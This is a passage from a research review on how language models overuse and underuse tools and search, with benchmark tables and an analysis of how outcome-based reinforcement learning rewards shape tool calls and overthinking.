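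Six models answered the second kind of question without the tool and then with it. In a third condition, they answered it with the tool just after using the tool successfully in the same conversation.

| Model | Right, no tool | Right, tool available | Called the tool | Called it after a previous use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4% | 23.4% | 7.8% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 59.4% | 19.4% | 18.8% |
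| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 65.6% | 26.0% | 22.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 95.8% | 94.6% | 2.4% | 1.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6% | 100.0% | 16.0% | 2.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 76.0% | 53.0% |

Across the six models, accuracy fell from 98.2% to 63.5% when the tool was available. In many of the failures, the models made no call. Flash-Lite correctly identified an anemometer without a tool, but with the weather tool available, it replied that it could only provide weather information. Grok made useless calls on 16% of the questions and still answered every one correctly.

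Paturi and colleagues think some models read a narrow tool as a limit on what they may answer. To test this, they added an instruction saying that tools are optional and don't restrict the model's general knowledge. Accuracy with the tool available rose by 45.6 percentage points for Llama and 41.0 for Flash-Lite, which supports their explanation. With the instruction, however, GPT-OSS-20B called the tool on only 72.4% of the questions that needed it, down from 94.4%.

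These results make any comparison between a model with tools and the same model without them harder to interpret. If accuracy drops when tools are available, the calls may not be the cause, and a model that makes few calls may still have poor judgment. Flash-Lite would score nearly perfectly on a test that counted only unneeded calls, although it failed three questions in four.

The last column of the table shows that unneeded calls fell after a previous use in all six models, perhaps because seeing the tool work made its limits clearer. If a successful call made a model more likely to call again automatically, unneeded calls should have risen. The drop is only weak evidence against habit, because a habit formed over thousands of training examples need not grow stronger within one conversation.

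The study ran each question once per condition, and the judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is from the same family as three of the models. Still, drops of 34 to 76 points over 500 questions are too large to be due to chance. Llama's result is the hardest to interpret because it got only 35% right even on questions that needed the tool, though it called the tool every time. It may have had a general problem turning the tool's output into an answer.

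### Models that almost never call without need

Soni (2026) found very little overuse in most models on *ToolFailBench*, a benchmark of 1,000 questions in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate, of which 750 need a tool. On the 250 that don't, 17 of the 19 models in the main comparison made a call at most 1.61% of the time, and 12 never did. The 17 include GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They got more than 95% of these questions right, so they weren't declining to answer, as Flash-Lite had done.

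The same 17 models skipped the tool on 12% to 29% of the questions that needed it. Skipping was therefore the much more common fault in this test, although these figures count attempted calls that failed to run as skips.

The two exceptions were Llama-3.1-70B, which called a tool on 77.7% of the questions that needed none, and Llama-3.1-8B, which did so on 98.4%. Size doesn't explain this, since Qwen2.5-72B is slightly larger than both and never made an unneeded call.

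The main weakness of Soni's test as a measure of overuse is that the system prompt tells models when to call a tool and when to answer directly, so a model that would otherwise call too often can pass by following the instruction. Soni's tools also return specific facts, while the Python interpreter in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* could conceivably help with any math problem. These differences may explain why Qwen2.5-7B made 1.03 calls per easy question in that paper but no unneeded calls in Soni's test.

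*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* tested Llama-3.1-8B on arithmetic problems with a calculator available. On the problems it could reliably solve alone, the model called the calculator only 14% of the time.

### Searching for answers that don't exist

Some questions cannot be answered by searching. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) collected 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Some ask about things nobody knows yet ("Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"). Some assume something false ("How many eggs do tigers lay?"). Others leave out a necessary detail ("What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state). They matched the unanswerable questions with answerable ones of similar length and meaning, such as how many cubs a tiger gives birth to.

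The right response to an unanswerable question is to abstain, for example by saying that nobody knows or asking what the user meant. Nine models responded to all the questions, first without search and then with up to ten searches of a 2025 copy of Wikipedia.

Xie and colleagues report that search increased accuracy on answerable questions by 24.0% and reduced correct abstention by 12.8%. Both figures are relative changes. In absolute terms, average accuracy rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, and abstention fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. (The nine models' own figures average 53.6% without search, so the fall may be closer to six points than seven.)

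Most of the fall in abstention comes from Hermes3-3B, a small open model that abstained on 60.8% of unanswerable questions without search and on only 27.5% with it. Abstention among the other eight models fell from about 52.7% to 50.2%. On questions about things nobody knows, these eight abstained about as often with search (63.5%) as without it (63.1%). Their abstention fell by about four points on both questions with a false premise and questions with a missing detail.

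For the unanswerable questions, only 13% to 22% of the documents the models retrieved contained any sign that the question couldn't be answered, such as a statement that the facts were uncertain. When a search returned only such documents, the models abstained about 90% of the time or more. When it returned only documents that seemed to support an answer, they abstained less than 20% of the time. So some of the failures come from models believing misleading evidence, which could happen after a single search.

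The prompt also matters. Telling six of the models that they could abstain raised abstention from 50.2% to 60.2%, while accuracy on answerable questions fell by only 1.5 points. Some models had apparently been treating a definite answer as required, and a model that must answer has more reason to keep searching.

### How many of the searches were extra

Xie and colleagues also estimated how many searches the models could have skipped. For each question a model answered correctly, they stopped its run after each search and found the fewest searches that led to a correct answer. Six models made 0.62 searches per question on average when 0.36 would have been enough.

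The paper describes this as 70.5% more searching than necessary, which amounts to one extra search for every four questions. Lucky guesses early in a run may also have inflated the figure.

These counts don't fit the paper's claim that reasoning models over-search more. OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model, made 0.41 searches per question, while GPT-4o-mini, which isn't one, made 0.83. The excess was also smaller for o4-mini, at 64% compared with 75%. The paper bases the claim instead on its main measure, tokens per correct answer, which also counts how much the model writes.

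### Tokens per correct answer

A token is a word or part of a word, and AI companies usually charge by the token. Xie and colleagues calculate

cost of a question = tokens written + 0.25 × tokens read + 500 × number of searches

tokens per correct answer = total cost of all questions ÷ number of correct responses

A correct abstention counts as a correct response. If a model reads a 40-token question and writes 200 tokens, the cost is 210, with 200 for the output and 10 for the input. If it first runs a search that returns 1,000 tokens, the input adds 260 instead of 10 and the search adds 500, which brings the cost to 960. When the response would be correct either way, the search more than quadruples the cost of a correct response without any gain in correctness.

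The weight of 500 for a search looks like an arithmetic error. The paper derives it from prices of $5 per 1,000 searches and $0.60 per million tokens written, but at those prices one search costs as much as about 8,300 tokens. The measure therefore gives searches far too little weight by the paper's own prices and mostly reflects the amount of text.

Token counts are an especially poor measure of unneeded calls for reasoning models, which can use more tokens by thinking longer without searching more. Raising o4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high increased tokens per correct answer from 517 to 1,492. Accuracy on answerable questions rose by half a percentage point, and abstention on unanswerable questions fell from 46.6% to 45.4%. That drop in abstention could easily be chance, since o4-mini abstained on 49.2% of unanswerable questions at its default effort in the main experiment, more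 than at any of the three effort settings in this test.

The researchers varied o4-mini's limit from 0 to 19 searches. Accuracy on answerable questions rose sharply with the first search and levelled off at around seven, while abstention fell from 52.3% to 46.3%. Almost all the benefit came from the first few searches. The average of the two measures was 57.4% with no searches and 59.9% with a limit of one, and it reached its maximum of 60.9% with a limit of three.

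Over the same range, tokens per correct answer rose from 722 to 9,120. But these counts don't match the rest of the paper. The figure was 7,490 here with a limit of nine searches, compared with 1,020 in the main experiment, which allowed ten. Something else must have differed between the two runs. This experiment shows that extra searches soon stop helping, but not that o4-mini makes many of them when it is free to stop.

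The largest number in the paper comes from o4-mini-deep-research, a version of o4-mini that OpenAI built to research questions at length. It used about 38,900 tokens per correct answer, 221 times the baseline, which is a different model, GPT-4o-mini, without search. Compared with o4-mini with search, the ratio is about 38. Neither ratio measures waste, since a system designed to read many pages will use more tokens than a chat model on a one-line question.

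### Newer models and longer tasks

For models from mid-2026 onwards, the available figures mostly show how many calls a model made, not how many it needed. On the coding tasks in *GameLogicBench* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 averaged 51.8 calls per task. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 16.4, 27.0 or 47.3, depending on the software it worked through. This nearly threefold difference suggests that a raw count depends on more than the model. Some of the difference may arise because one long command can do the work of several short ones.

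There is very little evidence on the newest models. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) reports no tool use by GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4 Argon in one of its experiments, but the result would be the same if the models had no access to tools.

Models from earlier in the year also vary widely in how often they use tools on the same task. In one part of *Diagram-MMU* (2026), a benchmark about scientific diagrams, Claude Opus 4.6 used tools on 93.7% of questions and Seed-2.0 Pro on 8.3%. Claude's frequent calls were accompanied by consistent gains, so they weren't obviously excessive. Gemini 3.1 Pro used tools on only 18.7% of questions, yet tool access cut its response rate by 25% because it sometimes got stuck sending queries. A model that rarely uses tools but occasionally gets stuck this way may be worse for users than one that makes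 one or two calls on nearly every question.

In longer searches, the agent that searches most isn't necessarily the most accurate. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) found that GLM 5.1 was the most accurate agent in its comparison, with a median of 14 searches per question, while GPT-OSS-120B was the least accurate, with 33. The extra searches didn't necessarily cause the errors, because a weaker model may need more attempts to find the same page. But every agent found the necessary evidence 5 to 14 percentage points more often than it answered correctly. When an agent had the evidence and still answered incorrectly, it probably didn't need another search.

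*Making Every Tool Call Count* audited individual calls. A judge found that 69.0% of the calls by SenseNova-MARS-8B, an existing model, were both necessary and used in the answer. For every model in the audit, the most common wasted call was to the wrong tool, which looks more like a mistake than an attempt to gather more information.

*OverAct* (2026) asked people to act as the user and judge calls that went beyond the minimum a request required. They judged 71.2% of these extra calls unwanted, 17.0% neutral and 11.8% welcome. The researchers chose 100 runs that each contained at least one extra call, so the ratings don't measure how common such calls are. They do show that most of the calls the researchers counted as excess weren't helpful initiative.

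### Where models call too little

*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* measures both overuse and underuse of tools on arithmetic and factual questions, so the two can be compared directly. The researchers ran each question ten times without tools and counted the tool as unnecessary only if the model was right every time. They report each kind of mistake as a share of all questions, which depends partly on how many questions needed the tool. The table below instead uses the paper's counts to give overuse as a share of the questions that didn't need the tool and underuse as a share of those that did.

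| Model and task | Called when it could answer reliably alone | Failed to call when it couldn't |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 45% | 24% |
| Qwen3-8B, factual | 18% | 68% |
| Qwen3-4B, arithmetic | 15% | 70% |
| Qwen3-4B, factual | 34% | 60% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 14% | 74% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual | 21% | 57% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, arithmetic | 31% | 75% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, factual | 17% | 74% |

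In seven of the eight rows, the model missed more than half of the calls it needed and made unneeded calls at a much lower rate. On factual questions, Qwen3-4B usually failed to search when it needed to. Its unneeded calls (189) outnumbered its missed calls (153) only because it could already answer most of the questions.

These figures probably overstate underuse, because a question counts as needing a tool if the model fails it even once in ten attempts. A model that is right 95% of the time will fail at least once on about 40% of questions. But the difference between the columns is large, and on arithmetic a calculator would almost certainly have helped.

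Larger models also underuse tools, especially when only the user has the missing information. Part of *SMART* uses vague requests that leave out two to four details and gives models a tool for asking the user about them. GPT-4o asked 1.17 times per request on average, while the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B asked 3.77 times. The paper suggests that large models may be overconfident about what users want. Asking the user gathers information just as searching does, so a general tendency to seek information should have appeared here too.

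In *SciExplore* (2026), which tests agents on finding and combining scientific information, GPT-5.1 with search made fewer than two searches per question and had a low success rate. Systems built for long research searched more and did better on every task, though the extra searches may not fully explain the improvement because the systems also differ in other ways. *SciExplore* also reports that models often guess the answer from memory and then search mainly to check the guess. This can save effort when the guess is good, but a model that starts with the wrong candidate may never look for the right one.

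*FORCE-Bench* (2026) may contain a more extreme case. On questions about companies' financial performance, Claude Opus 4.7 made a median of zero tool calls, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 made 12. Financial results change every quarter, so relying on memory is risky. But Opus took almost as long as if it had been searching, and the paper says the software may have failed to record some of its calls.

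Overuse is therefore widespread, but it isn't a general tendency of tool-using models. It is most likely when a tool could conceivably help with every question, as a Python interpreter could in math, and when nothing in the prompt discourages calls. Underuse is the bigger problem when a model remembers a plausible but unreliable answer, or when it needs to ask the user or keep researching. A model that pursued information because it was useful would do nearly the opposite, calling tools most where they could add the most. The 17 models in Soni's main group come closest to this, but they had instructions telling them when to call.

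## Whether training rewards gathering more than a question needs

A model that searches for facts it already knows may have learned this in training. Researchers train most search agents by rewarding right answers, and *Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025) points out that few studies have checked whether this teaches a model to search well. On a hard question this reward favors searching, on an easy one it usually has no direct effect, and on a question with no answer it gives the model no reason to stop looking.

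### Hard questions

Group relative policy optimization compares a model's attempts at a question with one another. The full formula for an attempt's advantage is

advantage = (its reward − the group's mean reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

where the standard deviation measures how far the rewards typically lie from the mean. A positive advantage makes the steps in that attempt more likely in future, a negative one makes them less likely, and a larger number means a larger change.

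Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a hard question, four with a search engine and four from memory. Three of the attempts with search are right, and one from memory is right by a lucky guess. If right answers score 1 and wrong ones score 0, the mean and standard deviation of the scores are both 0.5.

| Attempts | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 3 that search and are right | 1 | +1 |
| 1 that searches and is wrong | 0 | −1 |
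| 1 that guesses right | 1 | +1 |
| 3 that guess wrong | 0 | −1 |

Attempts that search have an average advantage of +0.5, and those that don't have an average of −0.5. After training on many questions like this one, the model searches more, as its trainers want.

Redundant searches are different because the reward neither encourages nor discourages them on average, unless they use up the model's limit on actions or mislead it. Suppose one of the successful attempts found the answer with its first search and then ran two more. All three searches get an advantage of +1, but an attempt that stopped after the first search gets +1 too. Once the model has the evidence, searching again and answering now lead to the same score, so on average the updates toward each cancel out and the model doesn't come to favor either one.

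Some versions of the algorithm shift this balance slightly. The version Jin and colleagues describe divides each attempt's effect on training by the number of tokens the model wrote, so each token in a long attempt counts for less. This favors short attempts among the right ones and long attempts among the wrong ones. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* used DAPO, a variant that gives every token the same weight.

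### Easy questions

Suppose all eight attempts at an easy question are right, four of them after an unnecessary search. Every reward is 1 and the mean is 1, so every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, so programs add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero.) The algorithm therefore neither encourages nor discourages the four searches. DAPO drops any group in which all the attempts are right or all are wrong, so a question that a model always gets right has no effect on training, however many calls the model makes.

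In proximal policy optimization, the learned prediction of the score should approach 1 on an easy question, so any attempt also gets little advantage.

Some setups, such as that of Jin and colleagues, penalize the model for drifting away from its original behavior. This penalty applies even when every advantage is zero, so it still weakly pulls the model back towards answering easy questions from memory if the original model did so. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* set this penalty to zero.

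Questions that the model nearly always answers correctly do affect training. If seven attempts are right and the eighth goes wrong after a misleading search, the eighth gets an advantage of −2.65 and the others get +0.38 each. Training therefore penalizes a harmful search on an easy question, heavily so when the harm is rare. But the single failure could equally be an attempt to answer from memory, in which case the large penalty falls on not searching.

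The model in the earlier example is right 90% of the time from memory and 95% of the time after a search. With four attempts of each kind, all eight succeed in about 53% of groups, and the model learns nothing from those groups. In the other groups, an attempt from memory is twice as likely to have failed as one with a search. Training therefore slowly pushes the model towards searching, even though it would usually have been right from memory.

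### How small a gain training can detect

*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* similarly argues that if tool calls carry no penalty, any gain in accuracy justifies a call, even a gain of one in ten thousand. But the argument doesn't show that training would find the behavior that earns the most reward, and for very small gains it probably wouldn't.

Tang and colleagues trained on 512 questions per step with eight attempts at each, or about 1.2 million attempts in 300 steps. Suppose the model searched in half of these attempts and succeeded about 90% of the time whether or not it searched. Chance alone would typically make the two success rates differ by about 0.05 percentage points, so a true gain of 0.01 points from searching would be too small to detect, while a gain of 5 points would be easy to see.

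The argument also doesn't explain calls that gain nothing or that lower accuracy. It compares one call with none, so it doesn't address how many calls a model will make, or why it would search a third time after the second search has answered the question. To explain such calls, we need either a mistaken belief about what the tool will add or a habit that the model learned on other questions.

### Training runs in which calls increased

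In the outcome-only run that Tang and colleagues tracked, attempts without a search had almost disappeared by step 50, while the share of redundant searches kept rising towards half. The training questions help explain why the model came to search on almost every attempt. Some were real Google queries from the Natural Questions dataset, and the others came from HotpotQA, whose questions need evidence from several Wikipedia pages. Even at step 300, the model could answer only 24.3% of the training questions without searching, so always searching was close to the best simple rule when the habit formed.

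Once a model follows that rule, the habit is hard to undo with an outcome-only reward. If only one attempt in a hundred skips the search, a group of eight contains such an attempt about 8% of the time. If all eight attempts succeed, every advantage is zero. If only the attempt without a search fails, its advantage is −2.65. Training reinforces skipping the search only when that attempt succeeds and some of the searching attempts fail.

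By the end of training, the outcome-only models searched on every question they could have answered from memory. On average, though, they searched less on easier sets.

| Outcome-only model | TriviaQA (mostly one fact) | 2WikiMultiHopQA (several facts) | Seven sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.87 | 2.63 | 2.26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.26 | 3.86 | 2.94 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.70 | 2.89 | 2.21 |

The models adjusted how much they searched to the question, whereas an agent searching purely by rote would have made about the same number of searches on each set. But their baseline number of searches was too high. Before training, the 7B model could already answer 55.7% of the TriviaQA questions from memory.

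*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* reports the other much-cited curve. Qwen2.5 models were trained on worked examples of solving math problems with Python, then with an outcome-only reward. The 7B model went from 2.2 to 6.8 tool turns per problem, with a limit of 16.

That increase isn't all overuse. The paper measured it on the AIME, a difficult American high-school math competition, where the model also became much more accurate. To separate useful calls from excess ones, the paper estimated the most calls the model would reasonably need to answer correctly, and the trained models consistently exceeded that number. But the estimate came from the models before reinforcement learning, when they could solve fewer of the problems. The problems they learned to solve later may have needed more calls.

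The two papers trained models that are small by current standards (3 to 32 billion parameters) on either factual questions or math. Larger models trained on a mixture of tasks get many more examples where a tool is useless, and may learn a different rule for when to use one.

### Whether the habit spreads from hard questions to easy ones

Since groups in which every attempt is right have no direct effect, any extra calls on very easy questions must come from somewhere else. One likely source is training on hard questions, because the same parameters control the model's behavior on both. Redundant searches could spread in a similar way, since searching again is often useful before the model has enough evidence, and the model may continue afterward.

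*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* gives some evidence on this, because it tested the same models on easy grade-school problems (GSM8K) and on the AIME. The table shows tool calls per problem, with accuracy in brackets, for the original models and after both stages of training.

| Model | GSM8K | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, original | 1.5 (61%) | 1.4 (10%) | 1.5 (3%) |
| 7B, trained | 2.2 (92%) | 4.5 (40%) | 8.6 (23%) |
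| 32B, original | 1.0 (91%) | 1.4 (23%) | 1.4 (15%) |
| 32B, trained | 0.5 (94%) | 3.2 (57%) | 4.1 (55%) |

The 7B model made more calls on every set, as we would expect if a habit had spread from hard problems to easy ones. The 32B model made more calls on hard problems but half as many on easy ones, so the habit doesn't always spread. Larger models may be better at telling easy problems from hard ones, but size can't be the whole explanation, because ReTool-32B, which is the same size and had similar training, made 2.5 calls per problem on GSM8K in the same comparison.

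Sun, Chong and colleagues (2026) report a stronger sign of spread in *AutoSearch*, which normally rewards a model for stopping at the earliest point where it could give the right answer. Without that reward, a 3B model averaged between 3.2 and 3.4 searches per question on each of the six test sets, whether the questions needed one fact or several. On Natural Questions, it averaged 3.24 searches with 44.2% accuracy, compared with 1.03 searches and 43.7% accuracy when the reward was included.

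The model earned a reward for each search that improved its provisional answer, so this wasn't pure outcome-only training. But a search made after the provisional answer was already right earned no such reward. The reward therefore gave the model no reason to search as often on easy questions as on hard ones, so the extra searches look like a general habit.

Training may directly reward some of the searches that seem unnecessary in these experiments. For example, a question that Tang and colleagues class as answerable from memory may have a true success rate of only 60% without a search. If searching raises that to 90%, training rewards the search. Spread is needed only to explain searches on questions that the model almost never gets wrong without searching.

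A clean test would be to train one copy of a model only on hard questions and another on the same questions plus many very easy ones, with no penalty on tool calls for either. If extra calls on easy questions come from behavior learned on hard ones, both copies should make about the same number of extra calls, because the added easy questions would produce almost no advantages during training.

### Training runs in which calls stayed low or fell

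Training doesn't always increase the number of calls much. Jin and colleagues report that their model searched more as training went on, but models trained with their method still make few searches. Tang and colleagues measured an average of 1.25 searches per question for a 7B version, and Sun and colleagues measured 2.24. The test sets differed slightly, but the gap remains on Bamboogle, which both teams used (1.15 and 2.42), so the training method alone doesn't determine how much a model will search.

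A low average can hide many unnecessary searches. The version that averaged 1.25 searches still searched on 83% of the questions it could have answered from memory. It had learned to search about once almost every time, which is less wasteful than searching three times but shows little more judgment about whether to search at all.

Sun and colleagues also counted how often a model could have answered correctly before its last search. Models trained with Jin and colleagues' method could have done so on 2% to 13% of single-fact questions and 7% to 32% of questions that needed several facts, with the highest figures coming from the 7B models. A stronger model can reach the answer sooner, so it wastes more searches unless it also learns to stop sooner. When Sun and colleagues made models run a fixed number of searches on Bamboogle, the 7B model did best with two and the 14B model with three,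 and both did worse with more.

*ZeroSearch* (2025) trains models with a simulated search engine. During training, the number of turns dropped sharply, then rose along with the reward and levelled off. The paper attributes the early drop to the model learning to call the search engine properly. The later increase is hard to interpret because the simulated results became less helpful as training went on, and a model may need more searches when each one returns less useful information.

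Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, found a clear decrease in tool calls. They trained a model with 0.8 billion parameters on questions that required two to four linked facts, using three rewards, none of which depended on searches or length. In the longest run with a reward that gave partial credit for overlapping words, tool calls fell from 6.6 per question to 3.4. With a reward for exact matches only, calls fell for a while and then climbed back to 6.2.

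Jayadas and colleagues think a length limit indirectly penalized searching. The system cut off any attempt that reached 8,192 tokens, and an attempt without an answer scored zero, so a model that searched less was more likely to finish. Under partial credit, finishing usually earned some reward, even if the answer was only partly right. But under exact matching, a wrong answer scored zero, the same as a cut-off attempt, so the model had less reason to finish. Attempts that hit the limit were almost exactly the ones without a usable answer, which fits this explanation, but the researchers didn't vary the limit to test it. The figures above come from one run per reward, but when the researchers averaged the first 180 steps of all three runs, calls still fell under partial credit and stayed highest under exact matching.

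Agents that do longer research may face a similar pressure. The medical search agent in *QuarkMedSearch* (2026) also made fewer calls after reinforcement learning. On two sets of difficult browsing questions, its average number of calls per correct answer fell from 28.1 to 24.0 and from 40.0 to 37.1. The set of questions it answered correctly changed between the two measurements, so the reduction on a given question could be larger or smaller. After training, the agent also finished more of its attempts within its limits on calls and text.

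Training can also teach a model to stop searching. *MultiAgent-OPD* (2026) describes a system of several cooperating models in which the researchers rewarded the searcher for the final answer. The share of runs with no search rose from 0.5% at step 300 to 100% at step 400, and the system never searched again. Accuracy fell from 26.0% to 21.8% and then to 19.2%.

At step 300, only 49.9% of runs produced an answer, and about half of those answers were right. By step 400, the system had given up on search and 99.3% of runs produced an answer, but accuracy had fallen, so we can't say that the reward favored this change overall. It may have been an accident of unstable training, which Jin and colleagues also encountered when they ran group relative policy optimization for many steps. Once no run included a search, the algorithm had no successful searches to compare with the failures, so it couldn't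 easily recover. The opposite happened to Tang and colleagues' model.

Together, these runs are evidence against the claim that an outcome-only reward always makes a model gather more information. A model that starts out making few tool calls tends to learn to make more if its training tasks need them, and one that starts out making too many to finish in time may learn to make fewer. The reward only loosely constrains the number of calls, which can also depend on length limits, the starting model and chance.

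### Other pressures in training

The choice of questions is probably the most important of these other influences. Researchers who want to teach a model to search pick questions that need it, as Jayadas and colleagues did. DAPO then also drops questions that the model always gets right. As a result, the model rarely sees a question where searching is pointless, and almost never one where skipping the search increases its reward. It may learn to search before answering because nearly every question it practiced on required it.

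The starting point matters too. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* first trained its models on worked examples with tool calls, so they were used to calling tools before they received any reward. Tang and colleagues, like Jin and colleagues, told the model that it could search as many times as it wanted.

Graders who like long, well-referenced reports could add a more direct pressure. Suppose eight attempts at an easy question are all right, and the grader gives 1.1 to the four that cite a source and 1.0 to the four that don't. The mean is 1.05 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so the attempts with a citation get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1. These advantages are as large as those between right and wrong answers in the hard question above, although the bonus is only a tenth of the reward for being right. The formula divides by the spread of the rewards, so when everything else is tied,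 a tiny preference has a large effect. (A small penalty for each call would be magnified in the same way.)

A grader like this would reward searching even on easy questions, where an outcome-only reward gives no incentive to search. The searches might be useful, since a reader may want the sources. But if the grader counts citations without checking whether they add anything, training would reward the model for collecting more than the reader needs. Experiments that score short factual answers can't show how strong this pressure is in commercial research assistants.

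### Unanswerable questions

An exact-match reward needs a correct answer to compare with, so training sets for search agents usually contain only questions that have one. How the model handles an unanswerable question then depends on what it learned from answerable ones, where saying "I don't know" always scored zero. If one attempt in eight guesses right and the other seven decline or get it wrong, the lucky guess gets an advantage of +2.65 and the others get −0.38 each. Training therefore teaches the model to keep trying for a definite answer, which on a hard question usually means searching again.

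Adding unanswerable questions to the training set wouldn't help by itself. If the scoring program accepts no response to such a question, all eight attempts score zero, so every advantage is zero. The model would learn nothing from the question, whether it searched once or until it ran out of actions.

The experiment by Jayadas and colleagues suggests what happens when a model that can't find the answer gains nothing by finishing, as under their exact-match reward, although all their questions had answers. At the end of training with that reward, 10% to 36% of attempts, depending on the run, were still cut off at the length limit, compared with about 1% under the rewards with partial credit. On test questions that needed several facts, the exact-match models failed to finish 22.8% of the time. When they did finish, they were about as accurate as the others, so much of their lower score came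 from not stopping.

Trainers could change this by including unanswerable questions and giving full marks for declining to answer them. Attempts in which the model declined would then score higher than attempts in which it invented an answer. But if the model declined in every attempt, sometimes after one search and sometimes after five, every advantage would again be zero. The model could learn to decline without learning to do so after fewer searches.

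## Overthinking on easy problems as a parallel

If models search too much because nothing in their training penalizes searching, they should also overdo other things that training doesn't penalize, such as reasoning. A reasoning model can keep reasoning after it has worked out the answer, just as it can keep searching after it has found the answer, and a reward based only on the outcome is the same either way. Researchers call this surplus reasoning overthinking.

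### Thirteen solutions to 2 + 3

Research on the subject largely starts with Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*. They used a second language model to split each response into solutions, where a solution is any stretch of text that states an answer. When they asked QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from Alibaba, for the sum of 2 and 3, it wrote 13 solutions. The first was right and took 39 tokens. The model then counted objects, checked the sum by subtraction and converted the numbers to binary and Roman numerals, using 901 tokens in all. Chen and colleagues measure the waste with

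efficiency = tokens up to the first right answer ÷ all tokens

which here is 39 ÷ 901, or 4.3%.

They also tested QwQ and DeepSeek-R1, another open reasoning model, on three sets of math problems. Both models usually wrote two to four solutions per problem. In more than 92% of the responses that contained a right answer, the first solution was right. QwQ averaged 3.7 solutions on the easier levels of a competition-math set and 3.0 on the harder ones. If it had been checking its work because it was unsure, it should have written more solutions for the harder problems.

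Later solutions may still be useful despite the 92% figure. In up to 8% of those responses, the first solution was wrong and a later one was right, and the model couldn't know beforehand which responses those would be. Retraining gives better evidence of whether later solutions help. Chen and colleagues trained QwQ to prefer shortened versions of its own correct responses to the longest ones it had written. When the shortened versions stopped at the first correct solution, accuracy on 500 competition problems fell from 93.0% to 91.0%. When they kept a second correct solution as a check, accuracy was 92.8% and the model still used 45% fewer tokens than the original. One check seems useful, though the two versions differ by only nine problems. On the much harder AIME, the version with a check used 46% fewer tokens than the original model and solved one fewer problem out of 30.

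### Scoring too much and too little together

A test that only penalized long reasoning would favor a model that never reasons. Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *OptimalThinkingBench*, therefore scored 33 models on both easy and hard questions. One easy question asks for the length in centimeters of a one-meter steel rod. The hard ones are puzzles and competition math. A wrong answer to an easy question scores zero, and the score for a right one amounts to

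1 − (thinking tokens ÷ 1,000)

or zero if the model used more than 1,000. On hard questions only accuracy counts. The combined score is 2 × easy × hard ÷ (easy + hard), which lies closer to the lower of the two.

| Model | Right on easy questions | Thinking tokens on easy questions | Easy score | Right on hard questions | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 95.9% | 0 | 95.8 | 14.0% | 24.5 |
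| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 98.1% | 1,588 | 16.3 | 47.7% | 24.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking off | 97.4% | 0 | 97.4 | 32.1% | 48.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking on | 99.3% | 706 | 71.3 | 58.3% | 64.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 97.1% | 154 | 83.3 | 57.9% | 68.3 |
| o3 | 97.5% | 235 | 78.6 | 65.0% | 71.1 |

Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that thinking models often overthink easy questions without doing any better on them. But thinking raised accuracy on the easy questions by 2.2 points for Qwen3-8B and 1.9 for Claude Sonnet 4. If a model is rewarded only for outcomes, a gain like that is worth any number of tokens, just as a tool call that rarely helps is still worth making. The benchmark also counts only the text that a model marks as thinking, so it leaves out reasoning steps in the answer.

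Telling Qwen3 models not to overthink cut their thinking on easy questions by 23% with no loss of accuracy, and lowered accuracy on hard questions by only 1.1 points. Training had more varied effects. One method cut Qwen3-8B's thinking on easy questions by 45% but lowered its accuracy on hard ones by 13.1 points. Another cut a different model's thinking by 82%, while accuracy fell by 0.7 points on easy questions and rose by 1.8 points on hard ones.

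The amount of overthinking is also a poor predictor of how much it reduces accuracy. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) finds substantial overthinking in all six models it tests. Competition math had the highest overthinking ratio, 78.8%, but an accuracy loss of only 1.8 points. Graduate-level science questions had a lower ratio, 61.4%, and a loss of 17.0 points.

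A response can be too long overall and still explore each approach too little. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) describes models that abandon promising approaches to hard problems too early and switch to others. Their wrong responses were longer than their right ones, by 225% according to a summary in *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026).

### Questions with a piece missing

Models also overthink when no answer exists. In *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) removed one necessary number from each of 582 grade-school math questions. A good response identifies the missing number.

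| Model | Tokens, complete question | Tokens, number missing | Abstained when the number was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 156 | 103 | 54.5% |
| o1 | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |
| o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |

The last three are reasoning models, and they wrote 2.4 to 3.9 times as much when the question had no answer. The two ordinary models wrote less. Still, o1 abstained more often than either of the ordinary models, so long reasoning doesn't always prevent a model from declining to answer.

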